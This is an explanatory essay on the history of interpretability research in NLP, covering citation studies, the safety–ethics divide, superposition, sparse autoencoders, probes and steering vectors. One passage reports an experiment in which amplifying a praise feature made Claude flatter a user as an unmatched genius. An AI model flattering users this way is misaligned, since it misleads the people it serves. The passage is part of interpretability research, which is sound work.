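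Mosbach and colleagues also asked whether interpretability papers connect different parts of NLP. They measured this with betweenness centrality, using a network that links two papers whenever one cites the other. A paper's betweenness centrality measures how often it lies on the shortest path between two other papers, meaning the path with the fewest links. For example, if a translation paper and a paper on social bias do not cite each other but both cite the same paper on probes, a shortest path between them runs through the probing paper.

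The median interpretability paper scored 1.23 × 10⁻⁷, the second-highest median of any track after large language models, at 1.95 × 10⁻⁷. The scores are tiny because any one paper lies on very few of the paths in a large network, so the ranking matters more than the values. The high rank means that interpretability papers lie on paths between other NLP papers, but it does not prove that ideas spread along those paths.

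The survey gives some evidence that interpretability research influences people who don't work on it. Between March and June 2024, 138 people responded, and 61% of them did not work on interpretability. Among those outsiders, 60% said interpretability research gave them new ideas for their own work, and 65% said it changed how they thought about what models can and cannot do. Only nine of the 138 said it had no effect on their work. Most agreed that NLP would have progressed more slowly without it, but not that progress would have been impossible. People who worked on interpretability rated its contribution to progress lower than outsiders did. The respondents were volunteers, and 41% were PhD students, so they may not represent the field. When asked what was missing, some wanted more collaboration with experts from other disciplines.

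NLP interpretability was therefore not isolated from the rest of NLP. But Mosbach and colleagues measured what other researchers took from interpretability, while critics of the core community say it failed to use other researchers' work. Mosbach and colleagues also started only from ACL and EMNLP papers, and they warn that this could miss influential work from LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and Anthropic's website, as well as papers from BlackboxNLP and the main machine learning conferences.

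The survey partly avoids this limit, because respondents could name any work that had influenced them. Of the 29 papers named more than once, 17% had mechanistic interpretability as a theme. Mosbach and colleagues also mention the "residual stream" as an example of a new metaphor for understanding models. In this metaphor, from Elhage and colleagues, a transformer's layers read from and write to a shared vector. So by 2024 some NLP researchers were learning from the core community, whether or not the reverse was true.

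### AI safety and AI ethics

Many members of the core community came from AI safety. Several studies have measured how separate AI safety is from AI ethics, which deals mainly with present harms such as discrimination.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship. They used keywords and a language model to pick 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 people. They preferred co-authorship to citations because a joint paper is direct evidence of collaboration, while people cite for many reasons.

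About 83% of the collaborations were between authors in the same category. To find out who connected the two fields, Roytburg and Miller looked at shortest paths again, this time between people. If Ana has written a paper with Ben, and Ben has written one with Carla, the shortest path from Ana to Carla runs through Ben. As a broker, Ben can introduce them or pass an idea along. The 1% of authors with the most connections, about 46 people, were on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers.

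A few very well-connected people will lie on many shortest paths in almost any network, so that result alone doesn't show a fragile link between two separate fields. Roytburg and Miller therefore compared the real network with two randomised versions. One kept every collaboration but shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels. The other kept each person's number of connections but randomised whom they connected to.

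| Network | Safety–ethics paths through the top 1% | The same, after removing the 50 best-connected authors |
|---|---|---|
| Real network | 58.0% | 13.2% |
| Labels shuffled | 52.9% | 14.1% |
| Collaborations randomised | 38.3% | 3.6% |

Shuffling the labels lowers the top 1%'s share by only about five percentage points, so most of the concentration would exist regardless of which authors worked on safety and which on ethics. Roytburg and Miller call the links between the fields extremely fragile because this share drops to zero once they remove 100 authors, but it also drops to zero in both comparison networks.

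Another of their measurements is better evidence of a divide. 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. The divide looks real but moderate, especially since just over half of the 4,564 authors had matched keywords from both fields.

Roytburg and Miller treat interpretability as part of AI safety. A neuroscientist who co-wrote two interpretability papers could therefore appear in their network as a safety author, with no visible link to neuroscience.

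In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined what AI safety and AI ethics researchers write about each other's field. They gathered 3,555 papers up to July 2025, including everything from the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. The safety papers included both peer-reviewed work and preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field and, separately, on how far it combined ideas from both.

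According to the model, 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never referred to the other field, and many of the rest mentioned it only in passing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement" because they scored low on both scales. Only 59 papers both engaged seriously with the other field and combined its ideas with their own.

The scores are fairly uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers and at first agreed only modestly with the model. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed and changed their own scores when the reasons persuaded them. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but their judgments were no longer independent of the model's.

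Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a "deliberate refusal to engage", but a low score shows only that a paper does not discuss the other field. Someone explaining a circuit in a small model may have no reason to mention fairness in hiring, so the 95.4% does not measure neglect. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that separate fields can rediscover each other's tools without citing them, but they did not count how often this happens. They found that circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders appeared almost only in the safety papers, even though researchers in both fields worry about models that nobody can interpret. They acknowledge that their collection may miss debates on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

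In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety and ethics, mainly about research with human participants, and interviewed 17 of them. The 32 technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often than those who studied governance or the social side of AI. The interviews suggested that the fields largely shared goals, and that finding the right people and knowledge was the harder problem. One technical researcher thought there was "probably some prejudice" in AI safety against traditional academia.

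Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together. Their respondents were probably more open to other disciplines than most, so the survey may understate how isolated technical researchers are. The survey did not report separate results for interpretability researchers.

### What a missing citation can mean

Even a complete citation count for mechanistic interpretability would not show what its researchers knew. An author may cite one review instead of the papers it covers, as Elhage and colleagues did when they referred readers to a review of research on BERT. Researchers also stop citing ideas that everyone in their field takes for granted. Others learn an idea from a colleague and never find out where it was first published.

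The presence of a citation can be just as misleading as its absence. Mosbach and colleagues found that researchers cited influential interpretability papers most often as background, less often for their methods, and least often to compare results. Of the 50 most-cited NLP papers on other subjects, 28 showed no strong influence from any interpretability paper, although such papers often cited interpretability work.

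A fairer test would be to pick an earlier result, such as a known flaw in probes, list the later studies it applied to, and read them to see how many dealt with the flaw, whether or not they cited the original paper. The test would need to include studies by NLP researchers as well as the core community, since both might have missed the flaw.

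## Were superposition and sparse autoencoders new ideas?

Researchers in several fields had described parts of the idea of superposition before 2020. A network uses superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving the features overlapping directions. The core mechanistic interpretability community uses the idea to explain polysemantic neurons. Its members train sparse autoencoders to undo superposition. These are small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary.

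Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), who made superposition well known, wrote in *Toy Models of Superposition* that it "isn't a novel idea" and compared it with earlier work in mathematics and neuroscience. They knew some of the relevant work much better than the rest.

### Three features in two dimensions

A layer with two neurons has a two-dimensional activation space, with room for only two directions at right angles. To represent three features there, a network can assign them directions 120 degrees apart. We can write these directions as vectors w₁, w₂ and w₃, each of length 1. The layer's activation is the sum of the active features' vectors, each multiplied by that feature's strength.

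A later layer can read a feature back by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction. For two directions of length 1, the dot product is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles, and −½ if they are 120 degrees apart. An active feature therefore adds −½ to the reading for each of the other two features. This unwanted contribution is called interference. A ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged, can sometimes remove it. The table assumes that every active feature has a strength of 1.

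| Active features | Activation | Readings for features 1, 2, 3 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w₁ | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | w₁ + w₂ | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the ReLU recovers it exactly. When two are active, the readout identifies the right ones but halves their strengths. When all three are active, their directions cancel, and the activation is the same as when none is active, so no decoder could distinguish the two cases. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning each is rarely active, because then several are seldom active together.

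A feature's capacity measures its share of the space. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the formula:

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

Each of the three features has a capacity of 1 / (1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3, and the three capacities add up to 2, the number of available dimensions. A feature at right angles to all the others would have a capacity of 1.

### Distributed codes

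In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues defined a distributed representation as one in which each thing is represented by a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many things. The second half of that definition covers polysemantic neurons.

The word "superposition" is old too. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, quote a formal definition that Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, gave in 1990. A representation Ψ is superpositional if it represents several propositions together by adding up their separate representations:

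Ψ(p₁ and p₂) = Ψ(p₁) + Ψ(p₂)

The three-feature example adds directions in the same way. But Smolensky's idea is broader than the modern one. His definition doesn't require more features than dimensions, so three features at right angles in three dimensions would also satisfy it.

Interference was also a known idea. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) traces it to studies of Hopfield networks, a 1982 model of memory in which overlapping patterns disturb one another.

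In 1989, the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe compared ways for neurons to represent 16 objects, made from four shapes in four colours. A local code has one neuron for each object, so it needs 16. Another code has one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, so it needs eight. A dense code gives each object a binary number and has one neuron for each binary digit, so it needs only four.

Olah (2023) argued in *Distributed Representations* that these codes differ in two separate ways, rather than along a single scale from local to distributed. The eight-neuron code uses composition, because it builds each object from independent features. The four-neuron code uses superposition, because it represents more items than it has neurons. Using more of one strategy leaves less room for the other. For example, a layer of m on-off neurons can represent m features that occur in any combination, or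 2ᵐ items if only one ever occurs at a time.

Olah said that he was not claiming novelty, that neuroscientists or connectionists might well have made the same distinction, and that he would be grateful for references.

### Sparse coding and compressed sensing

In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field, working in visual neuroscience, offered an explanation for why many cells in the first visual area of the cortex respond to a short edge at one place and angle. They searched for a dictionary of image pieces from which they could build any small patch of a natural photograph, using only a few pieces at a time. Their procedure learned pieces that looked like the edges those cells respond to. In 1997 they extended the method to overcomplete dictionaries, which have more items than the data has dimensions. The method is called sparse coding or sparse dictionary learning.

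Compressed sensing is a field of mathematics that took shape around 2005. It studies when someone can recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a much smaller number of measurements. For a neural network, the long list would hold the strengths of all d features, and the measurements would be the layer's m activations. If at most k features are active at once, recovery is possible with

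m = O(k log(d/k))

dimensions, where O means "up to a constant factor". For a million features, of which at most 100 are active, k log(d/k) is about 920. A layer with a few thousand dimensions might therefore be enough.

The bound requires that at most k features are active on every input, not just on average. Any small group of the feature directions must also behave almost as if its members were perpendicular, which random directions usually satisfy. The decoder has to solve an optimisation problem for each input, which takes much more computation than a single layer can do.

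The three-feature example shows why the decoder matters. When features 1 and 2 are both active, the ReLU readout halves their strengths. A decoder that searched for the smallest non-negative strengths producing the same activation would recover both exactly. According to Shi and colleagues, the general pattern is that a single linear map that reads back every combination of k active features needs a width that grows nearly as fast as k², while sparse optimisation needs a width that grows only in proportion to k, apart from a logarithmic factor.

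Elhage and colleagues used compressed sensing's lower bounds on the number of measurements to calculate an upper limit on superposition in their small networks. If every feature is active with the same fixed probability, the average number active at once rises with the total number of features, so that total can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. For features active once in a thousand inputs, their formula gives a limit of roughly 145 features per dimension, multiplied by an unknown constant.

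"Toy Models of Superposition" also considers where the result it borrows from compressed sensing applies, listing how its networks differ from the textbook problem. A network learns its own directions, may ignore unimportant features, and can decode with only one linear map and a ReLU. The paper credits the field, thanking Alex Dimakis and Piotr Indyk, who had both worked on compressed sensing, for advice on connections to it.

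### Words with several meanings

The closest forerunners came from NLP. A word embedding is a vector that a program learns for a word from the other words that appear near it. In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues showed that the embedding of an ambiguous word such as "tie" is close to a weighted sum of vectors for its separate senses, such as the garment and the drawn match. They described the senses as lying in superposition and used sparse coding to recover them, with a dictionary of about 2,000 directions. Their work already contained most of the ideas in the later work on language models, including the method for undoing superposition.

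Other researchers tested whether sparse codes made embeddings easier for people to interpret. In the word intrusion task, a person sees several words that score highly on one dimension of a code, plus an intruder that does not, and has to spot the intruder. People can do this reliably only if the dimension has a recognisable meaning. Klindt and colleagues collected the results:

- In 2012 Brian Murphy and colleagues converted word vectors into sparse codes with no negative values, and precision on the task rose from 46% to 92%.
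- In 2015 Manaal Faruqui and colleagues used sparse coding on several kinds of embedding. Accuracy rose from 57% to 71%, and the people doing the task agreed with one another more often.
- In 2017 Anant Subramanian and colleagues got more interpretable codes than Faruqui's from a sparse autoencoder.

Subramanian's team trained a sparse autoencoder to make learned vectors interpretable about six years before Anthropic did. In 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied sparse dictionary learning to the layers of BERT, a transformer, rather than to fixed embeddings. They found what they called repetitive pattern detectors, which Klindt and colleagues think may be related to induction heads.

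The embedding studies left open how features affect a model's computation. They used word embeddings that stay the same whatever sentence the word appears in. A transformer's activations depend on the whole context and feed into further computation, so researchers can change a feature there and measure the effect on the output.

### Ideas that are related but different

Black and colleagues say in a footnote that neuroscientists call polysemanticity "mixed selectivity". The terms overlap but aren't synonyms. A neuron has mixed selectivity if its response depends on several variables in a task. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember a sequence of objects. Many neurons responded to combinations, such as a particular object in a particular version of the task. These responses spread the population's activity over more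 dimensions, so a simple linear readout could separate many more conditions. The number of dimensions fell when the monkeys made mistakes.

A neuron can have mixed selectivity without being polysemantic. The "red triangle" neuron in Thorpe's local code has mixed selectivity because it depends on both colour and shape, but Olah calls the code monosemantic because each neuron stands for one thing. InceptionV1 has a polysemantic neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts, and either one alone is enough to activate it. Superposition also has a different benefit from the mixed selectivity that Rigotti and colleagues studied. Superposition fits many features into few dimensions, though the features then interfere with each other, while mixed selectivity spreads a few variables over many dimensions, which makes their combinations easier to decode.

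Polysemanticity can also occur without superposition. If two features have perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives a less obvious example, in which a model has one neuron that is either on or off. Each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, and each feature is followed by a different token.

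- If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model predicts A's token with certainty when it should. The rest of the time it has to guess among three tokens. Its average loss, a measure of error, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens. Its average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without superposition, hoping that each neuron would have a single meaning. The experiments removed superposition, but many neurons stayed polysemantic. The researchers worked out that training favours polysemantic neurons because they give a lower loss, and they gave up on the approach.

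Disentanglement is a more closely related idea. In a review that first appeared in 2012, Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent argued that a good representation should "disentangle the factors of variation" in the data. For pictures of faces, the factors might be lighting, head angle and hair colour. Researchers then built generative models, which are networks that produce new examples, and tried to make each number in a model's internal code control one factor.

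In disentanglement research, the number of factors is usually no larger than the number of dimensions, as Templeton and colleagues point out. In superposition there are more features than dimensions, so the features cannot each have their own dimension. Elhage and colleagues suggested that this may be one reason disentanglement is so difficult. If many features are rare but collectively important, a generative model can benefit from overlapping them.

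Earlier work on disentanglement also applies to sparse autoencoders. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can disentangle factors from unlabelled data without some assumption about the model and the data. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found that the random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Dictionary learning assumes that features are sparse and add up linearly, so the proof does not rule it out, but its results may still depend on the random starting point.

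Bricken and colleagues compared two transformers that differed only in their random starting points. They matched each feature from one with the most similar feature from the other, and the median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the transformers' neurons. Features were therefore more reproducible than neurons, but many had no close match. Shi and colleagues still list instability between random starting points among the known failures of sparse autoencoders.

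### What the circuits researchers added

Olah and colleagues came across superposition while tracing a circuit in InceptionV1. In one layer they found a neuron that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. They expected a purer car detector in the next layer, but the network had spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They suggested that this saves neurons, and that later layers can still separate the two features as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Arora and colleagues had inferred superposition from trained word vectors, whereas Olah and colleagues could see in the weights how a network mixed a clean feature with others.

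One circuit could not show when or why this happens, so Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained tiny networks on artificial data whose features they knew in advance. One network had to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions, then reconstruct them through a ReLU. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. They also mapped a sharp boundary between the conditions in which a network does and does not store a feature in superposition.

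This went beyond compressed sensing, which shows that sparse data can be compressed well and recovered with a suitable decoder. Compressed sensing does not show that ordinary training will find such a compression, or when using fewer dimensions is worth the interference.

Elhage and colleagues also found that a network can compute with features in superposition. They trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were dense, each neuron served one feature. As the features became sparser, more neurons became polysemantic, until all of them were. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced some of the basic results from an early draft. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of their work would apply to real networks.

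### Sparse coding with a faster encoder

If activations are sums of sparse, overlapping features, sparse coding is the natural tool for recovering those features. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues called this recovery "a relatively standard *sparse coding* problem", though an enormous one. Lee Sharkey and others responded with interim reports on sparse autoencoders. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues built on Sharkey's work in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published their own work a few weeks later.

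Both groups credited the older method. Cunningham and colleagues call the task equivalent to sparse dictionary learning, citing Olshausen and Field, and describe their approach as similar to Yun's. Bricken and colleagues call the task "mathematically identical to the classic problem of dictionary learning". The formulas are close. Let xⱼ be one data point, let the columns dᵢ of a matrix D be the dictionary's directions, and let λ set how strongly the method favours sparse answers.

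**Sparse coding** chooses D and a separate list of strengths aⱼ for each data point to minimise

Σⱼ ( ‖xⱼ − D aⱼ‖² + λ Σᵢ |aᵢⱼ| )

**A sparse autoencoder** chooses D, an encoder matrix E and the biases b and c to minimise

Σⱼ ( ‖xⱼ − D f(xⱼ) − c‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(xⱼ) ‖dᵢ‖ ), where f(x) = ReLU(E x + b)

The first term in each formula is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. In sparse coding, the researcher has to fix the length of each dᵢ, because otherwise making the strengths smaller and the directions longer would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The autoencoder formula follows the version that Templeton and colleagues used, in which the factor ‖dᵢ‖ prevents this.

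The two methods differ mainly in how they find the strengths. Sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every data point, while a sparse autoencoder learns an encoder that calculates the strengths in one pass. Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun had already trained fast networks to approximate sparse codes in 2010.

Bricken and colleagues tried several of the classic methods before choosing the autoencoder. They chose it partly for speed, because they wanted to use billions of data points. They also wanted to find features the model can use, and a powerful optimiser might recover features that are present in the activations but that the model cannot access. An autoencoder's encoder resembles a layer of the model, so it should be about as good as the model at separating features.

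Neurons also have a different role in interpretability. Olshausen and Field used images as their data, and their dictionary items stood for neurons. Interpretability uses neurons' activations as the data, and the dictionary items stand for features.

The scale was also new. Bricken and colleagues learned dictionaries of up to 131,072 features from 8 billion activation vectors, taken from a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. But about 65% of the features in that dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

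Sparse autoencoders inherited a bias from earlier methods, because their sparsity penalty makes active features look weaker than they are. Suppose only one feature is active, with true strength a and a direction of length 1. The best estimate f minimises (a − f)² + λf, which gives f = a − λ/2. The estimate is too low by λ/2, however strong the feature is. Statisticians had long known about this bias in the lasso, a regression method with the same penalty. Templeton and colleagues described the problem as well known and thought it significantly harmed their results. Several groups published corrections in 2024.

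Experiments on the running model were the clearest advance over the work on word embeddings. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active on gushing praise and held it at five times its highest observed value. When a user claimed to have invented the saying "stop and smell the roses", Claude normally replied that the saying was old, but with the feature turned up it called the user an unmatched genius. The experiment showed that changing the feature changed the model's behaviour in the expected way, whereas the word intrusion task can show that people recognise a feature's meaning. This is stronger evidence than a plausible label, especially since sparse autoencoders can find plausible-looking features even in networks with random weights.

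### Did the core community rename "entanglement"?

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that "polysemanticity" and "superposition" were largely new names for what machine learning researchers already called entanglement, and that two groups were working on the same problem as a result. He criticised papers by Olah and colleagues from 2017 and 2020 for barely engaging with the earlier research, but acknowledged that the 2022 related-work section was much more thorough. The papers' text and references mostly support his account.

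| Earlier work | Olah and colleagues, 2020 | Elhage and colleagues, 2022 | Templeton and colleagues, arXiv version of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disentanglement | One sentence, no citation | Own subsection | Own subsection |
| Sparse coding | Nothing | Citation and brief discussion | Own subsection |
| Compressed sensing | Nothing | Own subsection | Brief discussion |
| Arora on word senses | Nothing | Absent from the idea's origins | Credit as an early source |

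In 2020 Olah and colleagues wrote that resolving polysemantic neurons was "essentially the problem studied in the literature of disentangling representations". They added that this literature tended to focus on known features in generative models. However, none of their 44 references would have helped readers follow up the connection.

They must have had contacts in related fields. Their acknowledgements thank Courville, who had co-written the review that made disentanglement a goal, and Olshausen, who had co-invented sparse coding. Olah had also presented the ideas at Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, and at the Redwood Center for Neuroscience, where Olshausen worked. These conversations may well have shaped the research, but someone reading only the article could not learn from them.

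Casper's criticism fits polysemanticity better than superposition. A polysemantic neuron and an entangled dimension both mix several underlying properties, so one word could have served for both. Superposition is a specific explanation for the mixing, and it requires a network to represent more features than it has dimensions. "Entanglement" does not imply that, so the newer term made a useful distinction.

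Other fields had also named the hidden properties behind data before the core community did. Klindt and colleagues list "sources", "factors of variation", "latent variables", "features" and "concepts" as terms that different fields already used.

The work on word embeddings is a better example of neglect. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues traced the idea of superposition in neural networks to two sources, the circuits work of 2020 and a 2019 paper, co-written by Olshausen, on storing several complete models in one set of weights. They did not mention Arora, whose work was closer to their own than the 2019 paper was.

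Templeton and colleagues trace "the modern notion of superposition" to early studies of embeddings by Arora and by Gabriel Goh, and say that several papers on embeddings anticipated current thinking in different language. Goh also co-wrote the 2020 circuits paper, so the idea may have reached the circuits researchers through him. Nobody has documented that route, and it is just as possible that they rediscovered the idea independently.

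The omission probably did little technical harm, because Elhage and colleagues had already identified sparse coding as the right tool. It may have mattered more for evaluation. Bricken and colleagues spent a long time looking for a simple measure of whether a sparse autoencoder was working, and found none that satisfied them. Word embedding researchers had been publishing word intrusion scores since 2012, which let them compare methods.

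Klindt and colleagues list only "qualitative interpretability" for both of Anthropic's papers. That is a little harsh, since Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well samples of text matched each feature's description. The intrusion task would have let them use human judges to compare their features with a decade of earlier sparse codes, though it would not have shown whether the model used those features.

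## What happened to earlier work in linguistics and language processing?

The word embedding studies that Elhage and colleagues left out in 2022 were a small part of what NLP researchers had published. By 2021, when the circuits researchers turned to language models, NLP researchers had spent about five years looking for grammar inside neural networks. Related work on recurrent networks went back to the early 1990s.

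### Testing networks on grammar

An English verb agrees with its subject in number, so we write "the kid plays" but "the kids play". A program that copied the number of the nearest noun would get many short sentences right but fail on "the kids near the dog play". Linguists commonly treat agreement as evidence that sentences have a hierarchical structure, because the verb depends on its subject however many other nouns come between them.

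Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, used subject-verb agreement to test LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. Recurrent networks read a sentence one word at a time and update an internal state with each word. An LSTM trained directly on agreement made errors on only 17% of the sentences in which four nouns of the opposite number stood between the subject and verb. Linzen and colleagues concluded that LSTMs could learn a good deal of grammar from this direct training, but that next-word prediction alone was too weak a signal.

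Two years later, Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues overturned the second conclusion in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better* (2018). They ran the same test and found that LSTM language models do learn such dependencies if they have enough capacity. Neither result explained how a network keeps track of the subject. To find that out, researchers had to look inside the network.

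### Finding a parse tree in activation space

From about 2015, researchers trained probes to predict syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length from a network's activations. Many found that lower layers encode local properties of the text. These probes tested for one label at a time, not for the whole tree that makes up a sentence's structure.

A parse tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "the kids near the dog play", "kids" depends on "play", and "dog" depends on "kids". The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. "Kids" is one link from "play", although three words separate them. "Dog" is two links from "play", even though it is next to it in the sentence.

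Hewitt and Manning, in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked in 2019 whether activations encode these distances. Let hᵢ be the vector at word i, and d(i, j) the tree distance between words i and j. The structural probe learns a single matrix B, the same for every sentence, so that

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ d(i, j)

An example shows why the distance is squared. Suppose B sends "play" to the origin, "kids" to a vector u, and "dog" to u + v, where u and v are perpendicular and have length 1. The squared distance from "dog" to "play" is then 1 + 1 = 2, which is the number of links between them, whereas the plain distance would be √2. The squared length of each vector here also gives the word's depth in the tree: 0 for "play", 1 for "kids" and 2 for "dog". Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix to recover depth.

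Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for BERT and for ELMo, a slightly older language model, but not for their baselines. In the blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt showed that joining each word to its nearest neighbour in the transformed space roughly reproduces the tree a person would draw.

NLP researchers also accused one another of overlooking related work. Computer scientists had been writing parsers, programs that work out a sentence's syntax tree, for decades. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) objected that the structural probe's design was "unattested in the parsing literature" and had no obvious benefit, and compared the probe with a more traditional parser.

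### Attention weights and single neurons

An attention head gives each position in the text a weight, which sets how much the head copies from that position. The weights are easy to plot, and many researchers read the plots as explanations of a model's answer. In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued in "Attention is not Explanation" that very different weights could often produce the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied with "Attention is not not Explanation".

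Much of the dispute was about what an explanation is. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the two sides disagreed over whether an explanation must by definition be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model really reached its answer. Researchers later separated faithful explanations from plausible ones, which a person finds convincing whether or not they are true of the model. Wiegreffe took part in the dispute, but the distinction has been useful to both sides.

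Other researchers found attention heads whose weights followed syntactic relations. Elena Voita and colleagues removed heads from a translation model and concluded that its performance depended mostly on a few specialised heads. Mechanistic interpretability papers still show attention patterns, but more of them now report interventions that test whether the patterns affect the model's output.

Researchers also studied single neurons. In 2015 Andrej Karpathy and colleagues looked through recurrent networks by hand and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. Fahim Dalvi and colleagues automated the search in 2019 by using a trained probe's weights to pick out the relevant neurons. That year Yair Lakretz and colleagues also disabled units in an LSTM to find the ones responsible for number agreement, which partly answered the question Linzen's test had left open.

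NLP researchers Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas also reported polysemantic neurons in 2020, the same year as *Zoom In*. Others argued that nobody could understand a large model by combining explanations of its individual neurons.

### State machines from the 1990s

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them. An automaton that checks whether a binary string contains an even number of 1s needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". Each 1 switches the state, and each 0 leaves it unchanged.

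Lee Giles and colleagues extracted machines like this from trained recurrent networks in 1992, and Giles continued the work with Christian Omlin in 1996. The researcher runs the network on many strings and groups similar internal states together. Each group becomes one state of the automaton, and the researcher records which state follows it after each symbol. If the grouping is good, the automaton predicts what the network will do with new strings. Few circuits account for a network's behaviour so completely, although these recurrent networks and their tasks were very small.

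Barez and colleagues compare this research with circuit studies of transformers. A transformer keeps a growing list of vectors, one for each position, instead of updating a single state. The old extraction method therefore does not apply directly, and circuit researchers were not obviously neglectful in leaving it unused. The question behind the method, which simple machine a network is equivalent to, is still relevant to transformers. NLP researchers such as Gail Weiss and William Merrill have used automata theory to study both recurrent networks and transformers.

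### Word arithmetic and steering vectors

Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues released in 2013, popularized arithmetic with word embeddings. If you take the vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the result is close to "queen". Researchers in distributional semantics, who study a word's meaning through the contexts it appears in, had already introduced similar methods.

A steering vector applies the same idea to a running language model. The researcher records an activation h₊ on text that has some property, such as a friendly tone, and an activation h₋ on text that lacks it. Adding the difference to the model's activation h, with a chosen strength α, pushes the output towards the property:

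h′ = h + α(h₊ − h₋)

Alexander Turner and colleagues, from the AI safety community, presented this method in 2023 as Activation Addition. A later version averages the difference over many contrasting pairs to make the method more reliable.

Nishant Subramani, Nivedita Suresh and Matthew Peters had published "Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models" at an NLP conference in 2022. They too added vectors to a model's internal activations to control what it wrote, but they found the vectors by optimisation. The main difference is that Turner's 2023 paper, subtitled "Steering Language Models Without Optimization", needed no optimisation. This made steering simpler, but neither the basic operation nor its name was new. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace both papers back to word arithmetic but do not say whether Turner's team borrowed the idea from Subramani's or rediscovered it,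 and the dates alone cannot settle this.

By 2017 critics had shown that the geometry of word embeddings depended heavily on how common each word was, and that some of its interesting properties were little help in predicting how a model using the embeddings would behave. Both steering papers improved on word arithmetic in this last respect, because steering changes the behaviour itself and anyone can see whether it worked. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that researchers should also check whether steering has damaged the model's fluency or accuracy.

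### Probes and the logit lens

The logit lens has a different history. A language model's last step turns its final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token it might produce next. In 2020 a LessWrong writer known as nostalgebraist applied this last step to the vectors in earlier layers:

logits = W · LayerNorm(h)

W is the model's own output matrix, and LayerNorm is a standard rescaling. After "the kids near the dog", for example, a researcher can compare the scores for "play" and "plays" at each layer to see where the model starts to favour the plural verb.

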